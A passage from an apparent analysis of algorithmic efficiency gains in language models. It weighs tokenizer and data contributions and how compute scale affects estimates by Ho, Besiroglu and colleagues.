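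The experiments also omit tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The researchers give a published but uncertain estimate of 1.68-fold for the gain from these. Combined with a threefold gain from data, this makes about 5-fold, which reduces the remaining gap from 28-fold to about 5.5-fold. A λ of 0.94, which corresponds to typical errors of a factor of 1.8, could account for the rest. The contribution of data and tokenizers could be smaller if their savings overlap with the other savings, or larger if the newest datasets are as good as their developers claim.

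Differences in scale can create a large gap even when compute is measured without error. The same experiments imply a total saving of about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Most of the language models that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so even with perfect compute records, their estimate would average over scales with very different savings.
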